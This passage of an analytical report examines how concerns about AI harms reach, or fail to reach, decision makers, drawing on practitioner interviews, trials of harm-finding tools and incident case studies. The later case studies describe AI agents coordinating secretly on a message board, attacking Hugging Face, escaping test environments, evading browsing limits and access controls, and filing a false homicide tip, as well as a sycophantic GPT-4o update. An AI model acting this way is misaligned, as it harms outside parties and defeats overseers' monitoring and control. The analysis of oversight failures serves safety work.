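Participants in the fairness study also used what Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking", attaching new work to a process the company already takes seriously. A data scientist had developed a checklist to help product teams spot racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. The privacy team already had a ten-question form that every product team had to complete before launch. The data scientist's team allied with the privacy team and added questions about fairness to the form.

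Product teams then had to answer the fairness questions if they wanted to launch, so nobody needed to persuade them. The data scientist said people from other teams later got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

Another form of piggybacking relied on engineers' liking for numbers. One product manager scored features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those that came without a fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said.

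The participants had doubts about these tactics. The data scientist thought relying on the privacy team might not be sustainable and wanted senior leaders to fund fairness work properly. A product manager who had borrowed the privacy process hoped to replace it eventually with a separate fairness assessment. Another said that numerical scores lost much of what mattered about fairness, although they made it far easier to talk to the development team. Everyone who had borrowed privacy procedures worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and smaller companies may have none to borrow.

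The youth policy manager at the companion's developer could try the same thing by adding a question about excessive use by minors to the privacy form, which every product team would then have to answer before launch. But this is much weaker than requiring teams to fix the problems their answers reveal, because the product manager could write "we will monitor usage" and launch the next day.

Both tactics depended on work that managers often didn't notice. Most of the participants' companies ignored fairness work in annual appraisals. Colleagues underestimated it too: when a UX specialist scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. A research scientist described engineers and data scientists walking out of meetings and leaving somebody else to turn the discussion into principles the team could use. In a case like that, one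 person can end up doing most of the work in a cross-functional process.

The study is good evidence that these tactics exist and that people find them tiring, but weak evidence that they make products fairer. The researchers did not examine the products, and people who had tried fairness work and given up were less likely to take part.

### Finding a harm without being able to fix it

The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had much more control over measuring problems than fixing them. Measuring a problem seldom interferes with other people's work, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature that the product team wants to sell. An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

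In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered this capability an important selling point. After negotiation, the product team kept it but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the product.

Participants who worked on generative AI also said that some problems that dominated the news after a public release were already known inside the company, which had not prioritized fixing them. This is the closest the interviews come to evidence about incidents, and it suggests that the people who knew about the problems lacked the authority to get them fixed. But it relies on a few people's recollections of cases they did not identify, and people are more likely to remember a warning that proved right than the many that did not.

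*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The problem may be smaller than that figure suggests, because the 80% would include an auditor whose client adopted nineteen recommendations and rejected one. The figure also doesn't measure how serious the rejected recommendations were.

Ahlawat and colleagues found signs that staff had too little access to product teams and too little independence from them. One participant said the great majority of product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end of development, and another said some teams kept their release dates secret. One ethics team could not get test access that matched the real product, so it had to write programs to collect the product's output. Staff also narrowed their requests in advance because they expected the product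 team to refuse. Moving staff closer to the product might have solved the access problems but made this self-censorship worse.

Three arguments tended to work for staff who had no authority: that a fix was legally necessary, that it would improve the product for users, or that the company was already in a public crisis. The legal argument was the strongest. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives.

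These arguments leave out some important harms. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work approved if it addressed no near-term legal risk and would significantly hurt the product. Teenagers' dependence on the voice companion would be one of these harms, because the launch was lawful, there was no scandal, and the obvious remedy would reduce usage.

Pressure to fix a problem quickly can also lead to a bad fix. Before public demonstrations of some new products, one company blocked a list of terms across all its systems, which broke other products. Several participants said companies often chose such stopgaps over changes to the underlying model or data because the stopgaps didn't delay the schedule.

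Several interviewees did not want more power. They thought that their job was to supply good information and that product managers should make the final decision. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still supported this arrangement because somebody had to weigh the risks against the benefits to users and the cost. This is a reasonable argument for having one accountable person, though it is less convincing if that person's pay depends on the launch date.

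### The personal cost of raising a concern

The 25 people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* mostly found product teams friendly, and engineers and managers said they were happy to help. Problems arose when a recommendation might stall a launch, or when its benefits didn't show up in the metrics used to reward people. Frequent reorganisations made the work harder because ethics staff relied on personal contacts and lost them each time.

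Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies, daily practices and results. A company might publish a policy and ignore it, or follow it with little effect on the outcome it was meant to achieve. A launch review that every product passes could be an example of the second case.

When formal policies have little force, change depends on individuals, who risk annoying the people they need to persuade. Ali, Christin and their co-authors found that staff took great personal risks when they raised ethical issues, and that this was especially damaging for people from marginalised backgrounds. A machine learning engineer in the 2023 fairness study described a milder version of the problem. As a woman of colour, she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness should be a priority, and colleagues who dodged responsibility for it frustrated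 her.

Speaking up can be hard on employees even when their company doesn't punish them for it. One person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues said that many of the team's volunteers had trouble fitting their volunteer work into their performance evaluations, so those hours may have gone unrecognised. A few interviewees described stress, and the researchers noticed that some people's voices changed when discussing accountability or ethical tensions. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the researchers do not say why.

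Job security is another concern. Several people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues were laid off, either before the research began or after their interviews. At one company, a volunteer informally took over some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off. An employee whose job is insecure has good reason to choose objections carefully, particularly when arguing with a product team that brings in revenue.

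Laws against retaliation may help an engineer whose employer fires her for reporting a danger, but they do little for one who misses a promotion because nobody counted her safety work.

None of these studies can show how common such experiences are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, company lawyers' advice or privacy concerns, and four participants refused to be recorded because of the risk to their jobs. The sample may therefore leave out the people with the most to lose. It may also over-represent people with a grievance, who have more reason to talk to a researcher.

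## Trials of tools that help functions find harms together

A few trials, among the field's very rare controlled experiments, provide the comparison that interviews lack. They give practitioners a tool for finding harms and count what they write down. But a harm on a list is several steps away from a harm prevented:

1. Somebody **lists** the harm.
2. Somebody with authority gives it **priority** over other work.
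3. A manager **assigns** it to a person who can change the product.
4. That person **fixes** it.
5. Somebody **checks** after release that the fix works.

The voice companion's developer only partly addressed the objection to daily messages, with the 10 p.m. cut-off, and nobody checked whether that was enough.

### How AI LEGO works

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a web tool for reviewing an AI system while it is still a plan. They first interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought someone with technical expertise should draft the plan, to make sure the team could build it. Five said problems arose when the developer handed the draft over. Planning documents were too technical or too scattered for other staff to see where the risks might be, and some of those staff relied on developers to explain the plan. General-purpose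 tools such as Google Docs and the project tracker Jira were either too loose or too rigid to help much.

In AI LEGO, the developer lays out the planned system as a series of linked blocks, one for each stage of development. The stages run from defining the problem, through building the dataset and training the model, to testing and collecting feedback. The developer responds to a prompt in each block. In the dataset block, for example, the developer describes where the data come from and how the team will prepare them.

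A product manager or designer then opens the plan, selects a block and sees a question about it, such as how the training process might go wrong. They write down any problem, and the tool attaches it to that block for the whole team to see.

Reviewers can also create personas of imaginary people the system might affect, or have a language model generate them. The model then describes concerns such a person might have about the plan rather than listing harms directly, so the reviewer still has to decide whether a concern points to a real problem.

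A persona of a 14-year-old might well have led a reviewer of the voice companion to think about late-night use. But the blocks follow a model's development, and the daily messages were the product manager's idea, so they might not have appeared in any block. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool mainly helps pass knowledge from developers to other staff, and that passing it from other staff to developers needs separate work.

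### What the AI LEGO trial found

For the trial, the researchers randomly grouped 18 practitioners in the United States into six teams of one developer, one product manager and one designer. Teammates did not know one another and worked in separate one-hour video sessions. Each developer wrote three plans, which the team's product manager and designer later reviewed independently.

Every participant used three methods: a Google Doc that included Harm Modeling, Microsoft's framework for identifying risks; AI LEGO with only the questions for each stage; and the full version of AI LEGO, with personas. The researchers varied the order between teams so that practice or tiredness would not favour one method. The plans were for products such as a gunshot detector and a résumé screener, based on real AI incidents with the names removed. Participants spent about 15 minutes on each and stopped when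 they ran out of ideas.

| Method | Problems listed per reviewer (mean) | Likelihood of harm, from 1 to 4 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with Harm Modeling | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO, stage questions only | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which method had produced it. Their initial agreement was 0.64 for likelihood and 0.51 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. The differences in the number of problems were all statistically significant, even with only 12 reviewers. The harms reviewers found with either version of AI LEGO were rated more likely than those found with Google Docs, but not more severe.

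This is reasonable evidence that reviewers write down more problems when they have a structured plan and specific questions. It is much weaker evidence about the value of mixing functions, because the mix of roles was the same under all three methods. The researchers also counted problems per reviewer rather than per team, so the averages don't show whether the product manager and the designer noticed different things, which should be the main benefit of a mixed team.

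About half of the improvement over Google Docs came from adding the personas, which one person could use alone. Several participants said the personas were particularly helpful when they had no colleagues to consult.

The conditions were also easier than those in a real company. There was no launch date, and the developers never had to respond to the criticism or change their plans. The trial covered only the listing of problems. The researchers' ratings resemble what a company might use to set priorities, but no participant had to choose which problem to deal with first. One designer was uneasy about relying on AI-generated concerns to set priorities, saying, "I don't know the truth or the priority."

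### Tools for people working alone

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool for people writing prompts for applications based on language models. It shows a warning symbol beside the prompt, news reports of related AI incidents, and possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The full version also has a diagram of uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit and extend.

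In the trial, 42 Google employees worked individually. The researchers randomly assigned them, as far as their schedules allowed, to start with Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a written guide based on existing resources. Before and after using their tool, participants had ten minutes to list the possible harms of a text summariser without help. People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms the second time than the first, and those who had used the lighter version listed 3.0 more. The guide made almost no difference. This suggests that people learned something they could apply without the tool, although the researchers tested only whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the changes differed between groups.

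Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, judged the 989 harms without knowing which tool had produced them. They found no improvement in likelihood or severity. But they barely agreed with one another, so they might have missed a real improvement. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on the same kind of scale. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the severity of this harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

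Farsight also does no more than list harms, which frustrated some users. One was glad to know about possible misuse but anxious that they could do little about it.

People who volunteer for such trials may already care about AI harms. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people without that interest by advertising a study of machine learning evaluation in general. Each of the 29 participants looked for harms in their own project, first without help and then with two AI-generated stories about how it might hurt someone. The researchers randomly assigned them either ordinary stories or "sticky" ones, designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one sticky story, a maintenance system neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

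Readers of the sticky stories spent 16.6 minutes on the second task and listed 2.3 harms on average, compared with 8.3 minutes and 1.3 harms for readers of the ordinary stories. They found slightly fewer harms per minute, so the stories may have worked mainly by getting people to look for longer. That would still be useful with staff who normally don't think about harms. The researchers sorted the harms by type but did not judge how likely or severe they were.

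Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they had changed anything in their projects as a result. Unlike the AI LEGO and Farsight trials, this follow-up covered attempts to fix harms, but participants' own accounts can't establish that a change worked.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial in which 71 people tried to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant, both with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while the human auditors decided what to submit. With the agents' help, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. These failures are stronger evidence than imagined harms because the auditors actually produced them. However, the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change,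 so an agent's error could easily reach the final report. The trial did not cover what happened after the auditors reported the failures.

None of these trials compares a mixed-role group with a single-role group or with individuals, and no published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to do so with people. The closest is the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, which compared teams of AI agents with single agents.

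### Templates and checklists

An impact assessment is a structured account of what an AI system is for, whom it might harm and what the company will do about it. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts to develop a template for one. It has spaces for the likelihood and level of each risk, the measures to reduce it, and who is responsible for governance. In principle, a team could use it to set priorities and assign at least part of the work.

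Eight practitioners from one technology company and five compliance experts read and rated two completed reports on an AI meeting assistant, one in the new format and one with largely the same content in a more generic format. They judged the new report more complete and broader in scope. Participants did not look for harms themselves or work to a deadline, so the trial did not test the step of listing harms.

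In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave 38 students roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist. Teams then completed one of three existing impact assessments for an imaginary generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise could change students' views of the risks and of how much responsibility AI experts bear for addressing them. The questionnaires measured the students' opinions rather than the harms they found. Students playing product managers also lack a real manager's knowledge of the product and have no growth target to meet.

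In a real company, staff may not use even a well-designed template properly. Before their trial, Nahar and colleagues observed an organisation that provided templates, training and personal coaching. Its data scientists mostly ignored the templates, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

The evidence on fairness checklists comes mainly from design work. Madaio and colleagues developed one through interviews and design sessions with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). This study, too, did not test whether teams with the checklist found more harms than teams without it. Researchers have held surgical checklists to a much more demanding standard by measuring what happened to patients.

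A checklist could still help someone who already knows about a problem but is afraid to mention it, because a required question gives them a legitimate reason to speak. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) recounts that some of the practitioners worried that advocating for fairness would get them "labeled a troublemaker". Madaio and colleagues later proposed combining individual ownership of fairness decisions with oversight by a designated approver, which addresses the assignment step.

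Widder and colleagues studied three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, as they played a card game pairing an AI product with a user or event that might cause trouble, such as autonomous food delivery with a blind customer. The study had no comparison group, and nobody scored the harms. Follow-up interviews suggested that the game could broaden a conversation and help people find like-minded colleagues, but was unlikely to change a product directly. People's willingness to criticise depended on who held power in the group and on what the team considered within its scope.

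The participants in the AI LEGO trial were strangers, so they didn't have the reasons a colleague might have to hold back criticism. For example, a designer who lists six problems with a stranger's plan might list only two if the plan belonged to a senior colleague.

### What a longer list is worth

A longer list of harms is valuable only if the company acts on it. Suppose a team has time to fix one harm before launch, and the severity of harms is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If reviewers list two harms, the worse one will have an average severity of about 67. If they list six, the worst will average about 86. A longer list therefore helps even if the typical harm on it is no more severe, as was the case in both the AI LEGO and Farsight trials, but only if the team can tell which harm is worst. If the team chooses at random, the harm it fixes will have an average severity of 50, however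 long the list is.

The disagreement among Farsight's raters suggests that choosing well may be difficult, although the AI LEGO raters did better. A long list can also take up attention. One Farsight participant thought that raising awareness without suggesting action could displace more useful work.

A prioritized harm still needs an owner. AI LEGO links each problem to a stage of development, which shows what needs to change but not who must change it. The tool also depends on developers' cooperation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always cooperate. The practitioners Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had far more control over measuring problems than fixing them, so a better tool for finding problems would not have removed their main obstacle.

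Checking a fix requires a record of how the problem arose. Park and colleagues showed their audit results to four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know what the auditors had covered and whether a successful attack would still work after a fix. The practitioners also wanted to evaluate the AI agents that had helped find the failures.

When a few messages can trigger a failure, an engineer can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. But to learn whether teenagers have become less dependent on the voice companion, the company would have to track their use for weeks after changing the daily messages, ideally alongside a similar group for whom nothing had changed.

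## Incidents traced through the people who could have stopped them

The trials ended before anyone had to act on the harms they had listed. Accounts of real incidents can also show what happened to a warning inside a company. For each incident, the questions are who noticed a warning sign, who owned the risk, who could have stopped the incident, how far the concern spread, how long the response took and what the company changed afterwards. Companies wrote most of these accounts about themselves, so the accounts are more reliable on dates and fixes than on who disagreed with whom.

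### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.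 This is a real example of harm from an interaction between changes, similar to the harm from combining warmth, memory and daily messages in the invented voice companion.

The update went through several kinds of check before its release:

- Automated tests measured its skill at tasks such as maths and coding, as well as its personality.
- Experts inside the company spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
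- Safety tests looked mostly for help that a malicious user could exploit, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide. A failure here could block a launch.
- A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

None of these measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

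The testers' unease did reach the people deciding on the launch, and OpenAI considered holding the update back because of it. The company went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test liked the model. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who comments on language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' vibe checks.

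That criticism seems fair, but the testers had given the decision makers very little to go on. "Slightly off" doesn't identify a harm or the people it might affect. If the launch process had put the testers in touch with the researchers who studied emotional reliance, the researchers could perhaps have turned a vague impression into a specific concern that could be measured. A cross-functional review might have helped by improving the objection, without giving anyone a new veto.

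OpenAI acted quickly once the model was in use. Staff watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours, so most users had the flattering model for less than a week.

The company also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback.

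These rules give the testers' opinions formal weight but not the power to block a launch, so somebody still has to decide when an impression is strong enough to stop one. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its account of the April decision, so outsiders cannot tell who had the final say or whether anyone owned the risk of flattery.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It permitted the chatbots to flirt with children and engage them in romantic roleplay. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the Reuters report as republished by Global News.

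This was nominally the kind of broad review that supporters of shared ownership recommend. A lawyer, a policy specialist, an engineer and an ethicist bring different knowledge to a document, and at least one of them should have objected to this passage. Either nobody objected, or the passage stayed in despite an objection.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. A representative told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*) and that the company had removed them. Meta did not comment on another guideline, which allowed chatbots to write statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race.

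Calling the passage an error doesn't explain why the approvers signed off on it. They may have signed a 200-page document without reading every example. Each may have read it only for problems in their own field, with the lawyer looking for legal exposure and the engineer checking that contractors could apply the rules consistently. Or some may have seen the passage and accepted it. Shorter documents would help with the first problem and a named owner for child safety with the second, but neither would do much if the approvers knowingly accepted the passage.

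Approval also made the problem harder to catch later. Suppose a contractor rating conversations saw a chatbot flirt with a user who had said she was 13. The contractor would have looked up the rule, found that it allowed the reply, and had no violation to report. The support agent who handled the mother's complaint about the voice companion was in the same position.

Meta finally changed the rules because of someone outside the company, a Reuters journalist. A letter from Sen. Ed Markey's office criticised Meta for leaving the rules alone until Reuters made them public. Meta says it acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions.

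The case is good evidence that several functions can approve a rule that almost anyone would reject on reading it. It is weaker evidence about harm to children, since a rule permitting a conversation does not establish how often such conversations took place. It also does not show that one accountable person would have done better, since a single head of policy might have signed the same 200 pages.

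### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an isolated environment. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

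People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before then. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No wider response that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation with an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
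| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
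| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the evaluations and linked them to the break-in the next day |

The entry for 5 July shows that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that a message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use about five or six weeks earlier. Without that knowledge, the leaders could reasonably treat the outage as a security fault in one service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the evaluations, and within about a day the agents found another way to communicate.

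By OpenAI's own account, staff noticed the signs and investigated some of them, but their findings did not reach the people making the later decisions. This does not quite match the accusation in California's suit that the company "ignored or missed" the signs.

How the company classified incidents may have contributed. OpenAI concluded that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety and security, and that recognising it can take expertise from alignment, safety, security and training teams. A security responder who traces hacking activity to an authorised hacking test has a fairly innocent explanation for it. An alignment researcher might have been more alarmed by the message board than by the hacking, because agents meant to work alone had started to coordinate without permission. The advice on 27 June might therefore have been a defensible answer to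 the security question, from people whom nobody had asked about alignment.

Of the four cases, this is the strongest argument for a cross-functional team. The warning signs were spread across groups, as the theory of blind spots predicts, and a weekly meeting between security responders and alignment researchers might have brought them together. Each group may also have assumed that another was handling the message board. OpenAI's accounts do not make clear whether the team that saw the board in May told anyone.

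#### Who could stop the evaluations, and who could restart them

In its description of 27 June, OpenAI mentions advice from on-call staff but does not identify who would have decided to stop. The company now plans to set out who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests that not everyone knew this already.

The decision to resume on 7 July was at least as important as the advice in June. By then responders had found a serious compromise and the agents' access was already off, so waiting a week to find out how it had happened would not have interrupted anything. After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a stricter approach that requires each type of work to meet conditions on its environment, network access and monitoring before it can resume.

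People with the authority to stop an activity also need a means of stopping it. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluations soon after it investigated the 19 July alert, and it reported that all work with the responsible family of models had stopped by 23 July. It halted training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. The company is now developing tools to find and stop evaluations anywhere in its systems, including a way to end them automatically if on-call staff don't respond to an alert.

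The agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, Hugging Face would probably have made the connection instead, because its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that two days before the alert, OpenAI had approached Hugging Face only "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer".

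OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company knew what to look for when it ran the comparison. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour in past runs. If the current system has the same improvement, its success on the July records is weaker evidence of how it would handle something new.

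#### An investigation of the agents, with little about the people

Outside readers of the technical report saw a problem with management as well as technology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a research firm for security professionals, went further and pointed to significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

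METR investigated the agents' behavior, so its findings cannot settle who was at fault. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans. Almost everything outsiders know about which staff knew what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these restrictive terms and asked for full editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. METR itself praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders early and sharing more than a thousand records of the agents' actions.

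METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. They could take weeks or months. To learn why a warning stalled, an investigator would also have to interview the on-call staff and read their messages from 27 June.

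### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a day before OpenAI's alert, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, pretending to be someone who might have seen a suspect.

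Anthropic described the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police had treated the tip as spam and had not passed it on for investigation. But they still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and reminded the company that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

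Whoever designed the test most plausibly owned the risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting a form. A colleague from legal or operations who read that list might have asked what would happen on a government website. There is no sign that the company required such a review for a routine test of a small model.

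The police complaint covers two delays with different remedies. Anthropic needed better monitoring if nobody looked at the test's records for weeks, and a clearer escalation path if somebody found the tip in August and then spent a month working out whom to tell. Two months is a long time in either case, although the company was dealing with more serious incidents that summer.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar break-in a week later and attributed it to a configuration error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity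 risks* (2026), a news story reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Sharing a task between two companies creates the same risk as sharing it between two teams, since each can believe that the other has closed the connection.

Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might well have missed the police tip, though, because that test was supposed to use real web pages and the model did not escape from anything.

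The October report covers three types of behaviour besides the form: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal in the cases it had identified. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

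It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a strong response, given that the tip was false and no detective read it. One advantage is that people who want access restored have to show that the monitoring works, so employees no longer have to argue, test by test, that a particular website might cause trouble.

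### The four cases compared

| | GPT-4o update | Meta's standards | Hugging Face break-in | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who saw a sign?** | Expert testers | Reuters; no known objection inside Meta | A team in May, responders in June and July | Nobody in time to prevent it |
| **Who owned the risk?** | Not public | Several functions approved the rules; no single owner is known | Unclear between safety, security and research | Presumably the test's designers |
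| **Who could stop it?** | Whoever approved the launch | Presumably the approvers | Not clearly defined before August | Presumably the test's designers |
| **How far did the concern travel?** | To the launch decision | From a journalist to the company | Not as far as the leaders handling the 5 July outage | Eventually to the police and the White House |
| **How long did it take?** | Four days from the start of the release to the start of the rollback | Unknown; Meta acted within weeks of Reuters' questions | About eight weeks from the first sign to containment | About two months until the police knew |
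| **What changed?** | Behaviour problems can block a launch | Meta removed the passages | New rules on escalation, ownership and restarts | No live internet in internal evaluations for now |

The warnings failed at different points. OpenAI heard its testers' concerns and overruled them, while the people who needed to know about the message board never heard from the responders who found it. At Meta, the approvers may never have read the passage, and at Anthropic, nobody was watching the test closely enough to intervene. A safety team with a veto might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it could not have blocked a police tip it didn't know about.

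A named risk owner would probably have made the most difference at OpenAI on 7 July. One person responsible for approving the restart would have had a reason to ask every team what it had seen. The Meta case suggests that naming owners doesn't help, or at least has limits, because many named people had already approved the document.

### When a warning did stop the work

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the clearest public case of a developer holding back its own training because of a safety assessment. The company confirmed the pause in its announcement on pacing its models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development in this way, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had also shifted resources towards safety.

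The staff who could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability could cite the halt that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI had imposed its first restrictions earlier, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused research use of its most advanced models for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

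OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Some outside experts thought the rule should have applied earlier. Two weeks before the decision on Astra, they argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that the models in the July break-in might already have reached the Critical level.

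The pause is weaker evidence about escalation than OpenAI's decision in September to delay a model at its researchers' urging, because OpenAI has not described any employee objecting before the pause.

OpenAI paused training again in September, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that the kill switch failed. If so, the company was willing to stop but had no reliable way to do so, two months after it had first struggled to shut everything down. Because the pause came after the escape, it could only limit further harm.

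Some people doubt that such pauses are really about safety. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, collected comments from users who suspected marketing or feared that laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish these from a real safety pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models were still due soon and that the August pause would affect later releases, so the immediate commercial cost may have been modest. But the same report describes investors disappointed by OpenAI's slow revenue growth, so it was a poor time to announce a voluntary delay.

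### Judging a warning after the event

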